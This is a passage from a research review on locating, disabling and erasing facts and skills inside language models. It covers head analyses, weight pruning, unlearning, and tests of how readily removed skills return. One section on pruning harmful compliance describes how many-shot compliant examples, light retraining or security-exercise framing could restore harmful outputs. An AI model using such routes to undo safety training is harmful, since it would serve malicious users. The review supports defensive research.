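A head can pass on different information for different tasks. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) translated heads' outputs into the words they make more probable. For some heads, these words described the task instead of answering it. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to name Japan's capital, for example, head L16H25 produces words such as "cities" and "towns". When the model has to name the company that makes a product, the same head produces "companies" and "firms".

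Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads and looked for them in 17 simple tasks. They compared prompts that state an instruction with prompts that only give examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both styles. The standard was low, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of prompts. The researchers also tested the heads' effects by inserting their average outputs from full prompts into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which give no task. Accuracy rose, and outputs from either style had similar effects. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect even when they came from the same heads.

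Yang and colleagues found high consistency within a task. They also found heads that are shared by several tasks but output different information depending on the task. Switching off L16H25 would disrupt both the capitals task and the companies task. A more precise edit might remove "cities" from the head's output without removing "companies".

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) changed the model's task by editing its activations, leaving the prompt unchanged. Each prompt listed three numbered facts about which points in a small diagram were connected, then asked one of two questions, either whether the connection in fact 1 was present or whether the connection in fact 2 was. The researchers measured the average difference in early activations between the two questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model read a prompt.

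In all 512 cases where the two questions had different answers, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B switched to answering the one that wasn't in the prompt. The heads switched too. Although the written question still contained fact 1, fact 2's share of the response rose by 97 percentage points in one of Gemma's later heads, and the corresponding rise in Qwen was 92 points.

The same head can also affect later components differently depending on the question. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled when the question changed from whether there is an indirect path to whether there is a direct connection, although the facts in the prompt stayed the same.

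Mohapatra and Bassett conclude that a component's role depends on the model's current task. For the heads that switch facts, though, this conclusion depends partly on how the role is described. A head that reads fact 1 for one question and fact 2 for another has changed what it reads, but "fetch the fact the question is about" describes both cases. On that description, the head performs one general operation, and the task only determines which fact it fetches. The two heads the researchers examined most closely were also a small part of the mechanism, since restoring either one to its original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer.

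### When removing a component helps

A component that two tasks share can also be a compromise that suits neither. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. They switched off each head separately, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried all 175 sets of one, two or three of them. They then tested the best set on new examples.

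In SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, switching off at most three of its 576 heads raised accuracy on arithmetic from 70.4% to 83.5%. Scores also rose in the other 11 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on the MBPP programming exercises, but most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 points. SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points on MBPP amounts to eight more correct programs out of 500, which could easily be luck.

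To explain how training might produce such heads, the researchers analyzed a simple attention model with two tasks. Both tasks supply the same input signal. Task A should ignore it, while task B should multiply it by some number $a$. The model has to use a single multiplier $w$ for both, so its errors from this signal are

$$R_A = w^2, \qquad R_B = (w-a)^2$$

Training minimizes the sum of the two errors, which gives $w = a/2$. If $a$ is 2, then $w$ is 1 and each task has an error of 1. Suppose one head supplies the whole multiplier. Switching it off makes $w$ zero, so the error on task A falls to 0, but the error on task B rises to 4 and the total error rises from 2 to 4.

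This only works if the head carries nothing else that task A needs. The model has three heads, and each task also has a useful signal of its own. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if training starts from very small random weights, each of the three signals ends up almost entirely in one head, and every head is equally likely to be the one. The chance that the conflicting signal has a head to itself is therefore

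$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{9}$$

The researchers say this is one possible mechanism, and that they haven't shown it to be the cause in real language models. In the simple model, $w$ can't change with the task, whereas a language model can adjust its heads to suit the question, as Mohapatra and Bassett found. A conflict like this could arise only if that adjustment were incomplete. The theory predicts that other tasks get worse, but the main results don't show whether this happened, because they give scores only for the task that improved.

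If the theory is right, some of the sharing that makes skills hard to separate is interference, and removing it could improve the skills a developer wants to keep.

### How this fits with the discovery of a few math heads

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switching off five heads greatly reduced a model's ability to do math but barely affected its results on general tests. Differences in what each study removed explain most of the apparent conflict between this result and the sharing described above.

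Bair and colleagues switched off five of the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct. Li and Subramani's addition circuit for the same model has 60 components, including every MLP block. Even if a few heads in that circuit were needed only for math, removing the whole circuit would not reveal their separate effect. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

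Bair and colleagues picked heads for their effect on accuracy, then discarded the ones that mattered across tasks. Li and Subramani kept every component with a high attribution score, whether or not other tasks needed it. Bair and colleagues' finding that some heads matter mainly for math and Li and Subramani's finding that most of the components a task uses are shared with other tasks can therefore both be true of the same model.

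Bair and colleagues did not switch off MLP blocks, which account for much of the sharing in the other studies. A single block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons. Suppose that addition and science questions each depend on 200 of them, chosen at random. The two sets would have only about five neurons in common, but both tasks would fail if the whole block were switched off. Finding that two tasks need the same MLP block therefore doesn't show that they use the same neurons within it.

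Even among heads, the amount of sharing depends on the cutoff. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, searched a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model for the heads that matter for judging grammar, checking sums and checking word problems. They ran the search 20 times and ranked the heads by how often it selected them. With a loose cutoff, grammar and sums shared about 20% of their heads. A stricter cutoff reduced this to about 9%, and the strongest heads hardly overlapped.

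Chowdhary and colleagues also found that the strongest heads for sums and word problems were mostly different. This is surprising because Bair and colleagues found math heads that mattered for both. The two studies used different models and measures. Chowdhary and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell correct statements from incorrect ones using the model's last layer, and didn't measure whether the model itself gave the right answer. The heads they selected also varied between runs.

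### What a shared component proves

One premise of the composition argument is that removing a shared component harms every task that uses it. Seeing two tasks fail when a component is switched off is stronger evidence for this than finding the component on both tasks' attribution lists.

Neither result shows that the tasks share a primitive. The tasks may use different neurons within the same block, or the component may pass on different information for each task. In Michaud and colleagues' parity networks, some neurons mattered to two composite tasks that had no subtask in common. Tasks that use different components could still share a primitive, since a model could have two heads that do the same copying for different tasks.

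A better test is to transplant a component's output from one task to another. If the component does the same thing in both, its output should still work in the second task. The outputs of lexical task heads transfer between two ways of asking for a capital, but not between currencies and capitals. A component that fetches numbers or names needs a slightly different test, because its output should change with the prompt. A researcher could take L15H18's output while the model processes the 47 in an addition problem, insert it into a different task that uses another number, and see whether the model behaves as if that number were 47.

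## What happens when facts and skills are tested by the same method

Researchers have mostly studied facts and skills separately, using methods so different that the results are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues, for example, located facts with single prompts but skills with averages over hundreds of prompts. A few studies have used the same method for both.

### Sorting weights by how many texts need them

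In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split a model's weights into parts that many texts depend on and parts that few texts depend on, without searching for any particular fact or skill. They then removed the parts that few texts depend on and tested what the model could still do.

They told these parts apart by their curvature. Changing many weights at once in fixed proportions moves them in one "direction", and curvature measures how sharply the model's loss rises as they move. A direction that matters to only one text in a thousand, such as a passage the model has memorized word for word, might have a curvature of 100 for that text and zero for all the others, which averages 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every text averages 1, so it ranks higher, although it matters far less to the memorized passage.

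For a single weight matrix $W$, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. Record the activations that enter the matrix and the gradients that come back to its output.
2. Find the main directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in the incoming activations and the main directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in the gradients.
3. Rewrite $W$ as a sum of pieces, each of which reads from one input direction $v_j$ and writes to one output direction $u_i$.
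4. Give each piece the score $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ is the average squared activation along $v_j$ and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared gradient along $u_i$. This approximates the piece's average curvature. It is high if texts often send strong signals into the piece and the model's predictions are sensitive to what comes out.
5. Keep the highest-scoring pieces until they make up 60% of the total score, and set the rest to zero. With four pieces scoring 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first two would stay.

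Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. They changed two of the three weight matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25, and didn't change the attention heads. They chose those layers because editing them worked best to stop the model from reciting memorized passages. They didn't use any facts or skills to choose what to remove.

The edited model kept much more of its original performance on some kinds of test than on others. "Open-book" questions come with a text that contains the answer, while "closed-book" questions require the model to answer from what it learned in training.

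| Kind of test | Share of original performance kept | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a source article | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% | TriviaQA from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Memorized text | 3–16% | Passages from the training data | 99.9% | 3.4% |

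Arithmetic declined more than factual recall did. If skills depended on shared machinery and facts on narrow machinery, arithmetic should have held up about as well as logic. The damage was also fairly specific. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in math but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

General damage to the model doesn't explain this pattern. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with Balanced Subnet, an unlearning method that uses examples of the unwanted passages to learn which weights to remove. Balanced Subnet made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than their edit did, but GSM8K fell only to 61.0% and TriviaQA only to 76.6%.

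The results for logic are less certain than they look in the table. The original model could barely do some of the reasoning tests. It scored 34.8% on tracking three shuffled objects, where guessing gets a third right, so it had almost no skill to lose. The improvement on Boolean expressions is 12 more correct answers out of 250, which could be luck. In the paper's example, the edited model still wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true. It gets the final answer right because it then combines that result with "False" using "and", where the original model used "or".

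### Reasoning that survives without calculation

One word problem shows how the edit could damage arithmetic but leave reasoning intact. The problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and wrote down 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260, but the edited one answered 220.

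This fits the evidence that attention heads fetch the numbers for a sum and later MLP blocks calculate it. The edit changed only MLP blocks, so the model could still pick the right numbers and put them in the right sum. But open-book questions and logic puzzles may have survived the edit simply because they rely more on attention heads, and an edit to the heads might have produced a different ranking in the table.

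Merullo and colleagues don't know why arithmetic is so fragile. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses for few other inputs. In either case, arithmetic would be narrow in that the model could process most text without the parts that arithmetic needs.

Facts didn't all fare alike either. The edited model's accuracy at naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original, but its accuracy at naming the largest city in a country or the lead singer of a band changed by only a few points. In general, the rarest relations suffered most. (The ordering by rarity is approximate, since it comes from measurements on an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.)

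The scoring method may account for much of this difference. A fact that appears in thousands of texts can add as much to average curvature as a general procedure. The scores also depend on the sample. If more of the 20 million tokens had come from sums, the parts needed for arithmetic would have scored higher and more of them would have survived.

Whether something is a fact or a skill therefore doesn't determine whether it relies on narrow or shared machinery. In this model, arithmetic groups with the names of chief executives, and logical reasoning groups with the largest cities. A developer can't tell how separable something is from the label "fact" or "skill" alone.

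### The documents that teach facts and procedures

An earlier study compared facts and skills by tracing them to the training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which documents had made a model more likely to give the answers it gave. The direct way to find out would be to leave out one document, train the model again and see what changed. That is impossible with millions of documents, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect from gradients:

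$$\text{influence} = \nabla L(\text{answer})^T \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(\text{document})$$

Training on a document changes the weights in a direction that makes that document more probable. If the same change makes the answer more probable, the document's influence is positive. $H$ is the curvature of the loss, and dividing by it accounts for weights moving less easily in directions where the loss curves sharply. Ruis and colleagues approximated $H$ with a method closely related to the one Merullo and colleagues later used to split weights.

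The researchers scored five million documents for two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple equations.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues did find the answer to a reasoning step in the data, but in documents that ranked outside the top 500.

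The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to demonstrate the method instead. For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, sometimes as a formula and sometimes in JavaScript. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. There was no such correlation for most pairs of factual questions or for most control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

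This supports the idea that examples of one skill have something in common that a researcher could find. It gives less support to the idea that different skills share parts, because influence scores for different kinds of reasoning question were mostly uncorrelated. However, code was unusually influential for all three kinds. The result is also compatible with the fragility of arithmetic in OLMo, because a procedure can work for every sum even if few other texts need it.

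Ruis and colleagues looked at only 2.5 billion tokens of training data, so they may have missed rare documents that matter even more for reasoning. They consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they did find were so relevant. Their method also measured influence only through the MLP weights, and it can't show where in those weights a document had its effect. For example, it can't show whether documents that teach addition influence every sum through thousands of scattered weights.

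Later work has made influence functions look less reliable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one on a set of texts and the other on the same texts without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the fact or pattern, those sentences must have taught it, and influence functions should rank them highly. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

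*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that, in tests with 25 artificial rules, no attribution method found more than 30% of the documents that taught a rule, although an ordinary keyword search found them all. If influence functions have more trouble with rules than with facts, some of the contrast that Ruis and colleagues found could come from the method. The slope documents are safer evidence, because anyone can read them and see that they explain the procedure. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) also supports the finding about code. In a model trained on both math and code, the examples that helped most with math were mainly math problems, but code also contributed noticeably.

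Other researchers have tested whether a model can learn skills from data that contains no facts about the world. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) starts a model's training with abstract sequences, such as strings of correctly nested brackets, before any ordinary text. It reports that training on brackets raised accuracy at finding one item in a long context from 10% to 98%. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), brackets helped with this task but several other kinds of abstract data did not, so the benefit depends on which data is used. A model can evidently learn to retrieve information from its context without learning any facts. This may partly explain why OLMo could still answer open-book questions after losing some of its stored facts.

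### Where a model learns something new

Researchers can also compare facts and skills by teaching a model new ones and controlling which layers may change. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, did this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on five kinds of material, with 25 invented items of each. They put the new matrices in all 32 layers in one condition, and in only eight early, middle or late layers in the others.

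The next table compares training all layers with training only the most suitable group of eight layers. "Learned" is accuracy on new or reworded examples of what the model practiced, and "transferred" is accuracy on examples that go beyond what it practiced.

| What the model had to learn | Learned, all layers | Transferred, all layers | Best group | Learned, best group | Transferred, best group |
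|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new word for a known concept | 99.7% | 84.9% | Early | 97.2% | 40.6% |
| A fact | 89.6% | 82.0% | Late | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| A rule about when to act | 94.0% | 94.2% | Middle | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| A rule of cause and effect | 100.0% | 80.2% | Middle | 98.5% | 68.0% |
| A procedure | 82.7% | 68.7% | Middle | 75.6% | 62.4% |

(For the rule about when to act, late layers were slightly better for learning, but middle layers were much better at withholding the action when the rule didn't apply.)

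Restricting training to a quarter of the layers hurt facts more than procedures, the opposite of what should happen if facts were compact and skills were spread out. Training only the best eight layers gave 58% of the full model's accuracy at learning facts and 77% of its accuracy at transferring them, compared with 91% on both measures for procedures.

New words for known concepts and new facts are the two kinds of material that most resemble single stored links. But a model learns the words best in early layers, which are the worst layers for learning facts. Grouping both as "facts" would hide this difference.

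These procedures may not be typical skills, though. Each had invented setup steps, actions and a condition for finishing, and the model had to reject incomplete or out-of-order versions. Learning one may be closer to memorizing a recipe than to learning addition. ROME's successful edits in many different layers also show that the best place to add something new needn't be where a model already stores similar things.

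Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiment with four more models and found some of the same pattern. In all five models, facts transferred better from late layers than from early ones, and procedures transferred better from middle layers than from early ones. But the choice of model explained 34% of the variation in the overall results, more than the 25% explained by the kind of material. Knowing where one model learns procedures would therefore give a developer only a rough idea of where to look in another.

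### Skills that depend on the language of the prompt

Researchers often find different neurons for the same fact when they reword the prompt. They usually test skills in only one language, so they could easily miss a similar problem there. *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by making a model play games against itself, with each side reading the rules and the state of the game in a different language. The tests used eight languages, three models with about three to four billion weights each, and six games, including tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker. The boards, cards and legal moves stayed the same, so if the skill didn't depend on language, each side should have won about as often as it lost.

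All three models played best in English on average, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest languages. Cheng and colleagues scored each model in each language by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing by the number of games. In tic-tac-toe, Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.25 in English and −0.22 in German, which means that in German it lost 22 more games than it won in every hundred.

Much of Gemma's skill was still available when it played in German. When the game stayed in German but the model reasoned in English, its score rose to 0.20, closing 89% of the gap. In a game about building a connected path across a board, the same change closed 61% of the gap. In poker, changing the reasoning language gave smaller and less consistent improvements.

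In the game of Nim, a failure to recall a fact can look like a missing skill. Players take turns removing objects from piles, and a known formula gives a winning move whenever one exists. The formula came up far less often when Qwen 3 and Ministral 3 played in Arabic and Hebrew, and the models also won less often. In most of the games where it did come up, they had switched to a Latin script while reasoning. The models had the strategy but couldn't reliably recall it in every language.

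Cheng and colleagues didn't run a matching test of facts, so they can't say whether facts or skills depend more on language. The two do seem to vary together. Across the eight languages, a model's average score in the games had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.92 with its score on a translated version of the knowledge test MMLU. A developer who tries to locate a skill by testing in English may find only one of the ways a model can access the skill. If the developer disabled it, the model might still be able to use the skill in another language.

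### Harmful answers and factual recall

One experiment appears to show that facts are harder to separate than a capability. Orgad and colleagues disabled harmful compliance by removing less than a thousandth of a percent of a model's weights, but failed when they tried to remove factual recall in the same way.

Their score for a weight is the weight times the gradient of the loss. If a weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the response about 10% less probable. Orgad and colleagues ranked the weights by their average scores on 412 harmful answers, then ranked them again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers. In the second ranking they ignored the sign of the score, because they wanted to protect any weight that had a large effect in either direction. Then they removed

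$$S_{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the fractions of each ranking that count as its top. If weights A, B and C were at the top of the harmful ranking and B and D at the top of the ordinary one, they would remove A and C. They chose $p$ and $q$ by trying different values and checking both harmfulness and accuracy on TriviaQA.

The test of factual recall used each model's answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions in place of the harmful answers. As more weights were removed, accuracy on TriviaQA and the ability to give harmful answers declined together in a roughly straight line in all three models. Pruning for harmfulness, by contrast, had sharply reduced harmful answers with little loss of factual accuracy.

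Orgad and colleagues conclude that factual knowledge can't be cleanly separated. But they tried to remove the general ability to recall facts, rather than one association or everything about one subject. The comparison is also lopsided, because a harmful answer needs facts but a trivia answer doesn't need anything harmful. In addition, the classifier that measured harmfulness gives higher scores to answers with specific information. Removing factual recall would therefore reduce harmful answers even if recall depended on its own compact set of weights. A better test would measure whether the model could still write grammatically, do sums or answer questions about a text in the prompt.

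The results for recognizing harm suggest that how well a capability can be separated from others depends on the model as well as the capability. Removing the weights for harmful answers left models largely able to judge whether a request was harmful and to explain why. Orgad and colleagues then tried to remove the ability to judge. In Qwen2.5-14B, they could do this and leave other abilities mostly intact. In Llama-3.1-8B, judgments of harm, accuracy on TriviaQA and the coherence of the model's writing all got worse.

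### A disposition is not a competence

Harmful compliance is probably closer to a disposition, a tendency to respond to certain requests in a certain way, than to a typical dangerous skill such as writing a working exploit. If so, developers have less reason to be encouraged, because a model could lose the disposition to answer openly malicious requests and still write the same exploit for someone who described it as a security exercise.

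One sign of this is that the effect spread across subjects. When Orgad and colleagues chose the weights using only requests for malware, the model also became much worse at producing hate speech and instructions for physical harm, which have little technical knowledge in common with malware. Its scores on ordinary programming tests stayed largely intact, although writing malware requires programming.

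The pruned models also refused more harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones. Llama refused 2.3% of a set of harmless questions about personal finance before pruning and 70.1% after. Increased refusal only partly explains why harmful answers were rare after pruning, because they stayed rare even when the researchers disabled refusal, and the models often produced repetitive nonsense instead.

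Harmfulness also became separable mainly after alignment training, which teaches a model which requests to answer and how. Orgad and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of training. This table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve without lowering TriviaQA accuracy by more than five points. In both conditions, they wrote the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

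| Stage of training | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37% | Not tested |
| After training on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 98% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After the model had trained on example answers, pruning worked mostly by making it refuse. The researchers could impair harmful answers without relying on refusal only after the model had trained on preferences. They acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of alignment from that of more training in general. Model size matters too, since they found no useful separation in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and the clearest separation in those with 14 and 32 billion.

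No similar training separates a model's technical competence from its other abilities. A model learns to find software flaws from the same kind of text that teaches it to program. Pruning's success with harmful compliance is therefore weak evidence that it could isolate the ability to write exploits. To test this, researchers would have to describe the task in a way that doesn't sound harmful and check whether the pruned model's exploits work.

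Examples in the prompt restored some harmful behavior in one pruned model, Llama. When Orgad and colleagues gave it 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, its harmfulness score reached 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for the unpruned model. Both Qwen models stayed close to zero.

The retraining that largely restored the behavior used 30 harmful requests and answers, and some of the retrained model's answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content. But 30 examples are far too few to teach a model what it needs to know about malware, poisons and identity theft, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning.

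## Whether a located skill can be removed for good

A skill is disabled when a model no longer performs it, and erased when the network has also lost what made it possible. Restoring an erased skill takes about as much training as teaching it to a similar model that never had it. Orgad and colleagues' pruning, for example, disabled harmful compliance but did not erase it, because a little retraining largely brought it back.

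Suppose a developer wants to remove multiplication. Testing the model on products that weren't in the unlearning data shows whether it has lost the skill or only learned to get certain examples wrong. Tests of addition and reading show the damage to what should be kept. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, can show whether the right answers are still present inside a model that no longer gives them. The most demanding measurement is how much further training brings multiplication back, and it needs a standard of comparison:

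$$\text{relearning ratio} = \frac{\text{training needed after removal}}{\text{training needed by a similar model that never had the skill}}$$

If the altered model needs 10 million tokens and the other needs 100 million, the ratio is 0.1, which means the removal mostly disabled the skill. A ratio near 1 would mean the skill was erased.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model can relearn a skill quickly even when its answers show no trace of that skill. They trained one small model on all four operations of arithmetic and a second on only addition and subtraction. They then trained the first model to imitate the second until their outputs were nearly identical, so no test of its answers would have found any remaining multiplication or division. But when the researchers trained both models on those two operations, the first learned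 them much faster. They also trained a network with random initial weights to imitate the second model's outputs, and it learned multiplication and division about as slowly as the second model did.

The two imitators behaved alike, so the difference must have been in their weights. Behavior alone therefore can't show that a skill has been erased. Lee and colleagues also found that ordinary unlearning lasted much longer when they then trained a fresh network to copy the unlearned model. That procedure comes close to erasing a skill, and it doesn't require locating the skill first.

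### Training a model to answer at random

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, an early study of removing skills, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) turned 21 existing tests into two-option questions. They trained Llama-2-7B on up to 1,000 correct answers from each test. To make it forget, they trained it again on the same questions, but on each pass they chose at random whether to train it toward the right answer or the wrong one.

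A model that had forgotten a task completely would get half of the new questions right. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a forget ratio, which takes into account how good the model was beforehand:

$$\text{forget ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy before forgetting} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before forgetting} - 50\%}$$

A fall from 90% to 86% would give a ratio of 0.1, and a fall from 90% to 50% would give 1.

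The model learned to answer the training questions almost at random, but this didn't always spread to new questions:

| Test | What the model has to do | Accuracy on new questions after forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 50% |
| CoLA | Decide whether a sentence is grammatical | 50% |
| ARC Challenge | Answer hard science questions | 50% |
| PIQA | Solve everyday physical problems | 69% |
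| SciQ | Answer science questions | 76% |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 79% |
| ARC Easy | Answer easier science questions | 86% |

(The 50% figures may be slightly too low, because the researchers stopped the training as soon as accuracy on the test questions fell below 50%.)

Forgetting tended to spread on tests that apply one kind of judgment to sentences in the prompt, but not on tests where each question needs its own piece of knowledge. We would expect this if a skill had a more regular trace in the model than a collection of facts. Interfering with a shared procedure on 1,000 examples should affect the next example too, while interfering with answers about magnets need not affect an answer about photosynthesis. Zhang and colleagues also found more forgetting on tests whose questions produced similar internal representations. MultiNLI and ARC Challenge,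 however, are clear exceptions to the pattern.

The forgetting wasn't specific to the targeted skill either. A model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions well, but it began to guess when asked whether one sentence followed from another. On many tests, training on random answers to a different test's questions disrupted performance more than training on random answers to the test's own questions.

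Even where forgetting did spread, it was shallow. A linear probe could tell right answers from wrong ones about as accurately afterward as before.

Later work found that the internal traces do eventually fade. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in six ways, then continued training on text that used only three of them. The models soon stopped producing the other three but could still interpret them in a prompt, much as someone who always says "couch" still understands "sofa". That ability began to decline only after orders of magnitude more training.

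The two stages have different causes. When successive updates push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When the updates push it in random directions, most of the movement cancels out and the distance grows as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a weight a given distance $d$ therefore takes

$$t \propto \frac{d}{\eta} \;\text{ with steady updates}, \qquad t \propto \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2 \;\text{ with random ones}$$

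If the learning rate is ten times smaller, direct suppression by training should be ten times slower, and erosion by random variation in the updates should be a hundred times slower. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate and found that the behavior disappeared at the rate expected from direct suppression, while the representations behind it disappeared at the rate expected from random variation. So training suppresses the behavior directly, and random variation slowly erodes the representations.

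They found a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model had nearly stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. It recovered French immediately if French returned to the training text early enough, but much less readily if French returned later. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have probed models that were still between the two stages. But a developer can't use this drift to remove a single skill, because the drift should also weaken anything else that the new training text doesn't exercise.

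### Deleting the neurons or weights behind a skill

Deleting parts of the network might be more likely to erase a skill than training the model to suppress it. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, made an early attempt to remove programming ability this way. They scored each neuron by dividing its average absolute activation on code by its average on other text. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores 6, while one that averages 0.9 on both scores 1. They deleted the highest-scoring 2% of MLP neurons, rescored the rest, and repeated this up to 50 times.

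In OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, reducing accuracy at predicting the next token of code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. When the loss on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. These figures may understate the damage to programming, since one wrong token can break a program. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text.

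Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to be more likely than other methods to remove a behavior instead of hiding it. They didn't test this, because retraining the pruned models would have taken too much compute.

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, deleted individual weights from newer models. They multiplied each weight by its gradient, as Orgad and colleagues did, and ranked the weights by the size of the result. They then zeroed the weights that were in the top 0.5% for code but not in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia articles. As a control, they zeroed the same number of other weights of similar size.

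| Model | Weights set to zero | Python (HumanEval) | Math (GSM8K) | Common sense (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8% | 81.5% | 78.6% |
| | Code weights | 0.0% | 18.0% | 68.4% |
| | Control | 59.8% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 38.4% | 54.0% | 82.4% |
| | Code weights | 0.0% | 32.0% | 80.8% |
| | Control | 32.3% | 39.0% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 48.8% | 68.5% | 69.2% |
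| | Code weights | 0.0% | 55.5% | 67.4% |
| | Control | 47.0% | 63.5% | 66.6% |

The models could no longer solve any of the 164 Python problems. The search used code in ten other languages, so the located weights must serve something more general than the syntax of one language. Llama-3.1-8B also lost most of its math ability, so the weights don't serve only programming, and the researchers describe them as "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". Part of the reason may be that the search protected only what matters for Wikipedia articles, so it didn't spare weights that code shares with math.

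Kum and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a list of weights found in one model still works after someone modifies the model. They tested three ways of storing the weights with less precision, three ways of pruning 30% of them to save computation, and LoRA training on 500 general instructions. For LoRA, the list came from a second copy of the model that had ordinary training on the same instructions. In all 21 pairs of original and modified models, zeroing the original list in the modified model reduced its Python score to zero or nearly zero.

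When the researchers repeated the search in the modified models, they typically recovered only about 60% of the weights on the original list. Repeating it in an unmodified model with different samples of text recovered at least 92.7% on average, so chance doesn't explain the difference. In 20 of the 21 pairs of lists, zeroing the weights on both lists did more damage than zeroing those on only one, but zeroing the shared weights alone eliminated Python ability in only four pairs. A model's programming skill evidently depends on more weights than either list needs to include, and more than one list can work.

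This is good news for a developer who locates a skill and later compresses the model. It doesn't show that removal lasts, because Kum and colleagues modified intact models and then zeroed the weights. They didn't test what an attacker would do, which is to train a model further after the weights have been zeroed.

### Blocking prompts that look like the skill

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, intervened while the model was running, without changing its weights. Their methods rely on many MLP neurons having a different activation range when the model does math than when it writes code.

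Their first technique, Neuron Adjust, treats a neuron's values on each kind of prompt as a bell curve. Let the curve for the skill to be forgotten have mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$, and let the curve for the skill to be kept have $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$. If a value $v$ looks more typical of the unwanted skill, the method will usually replace it with

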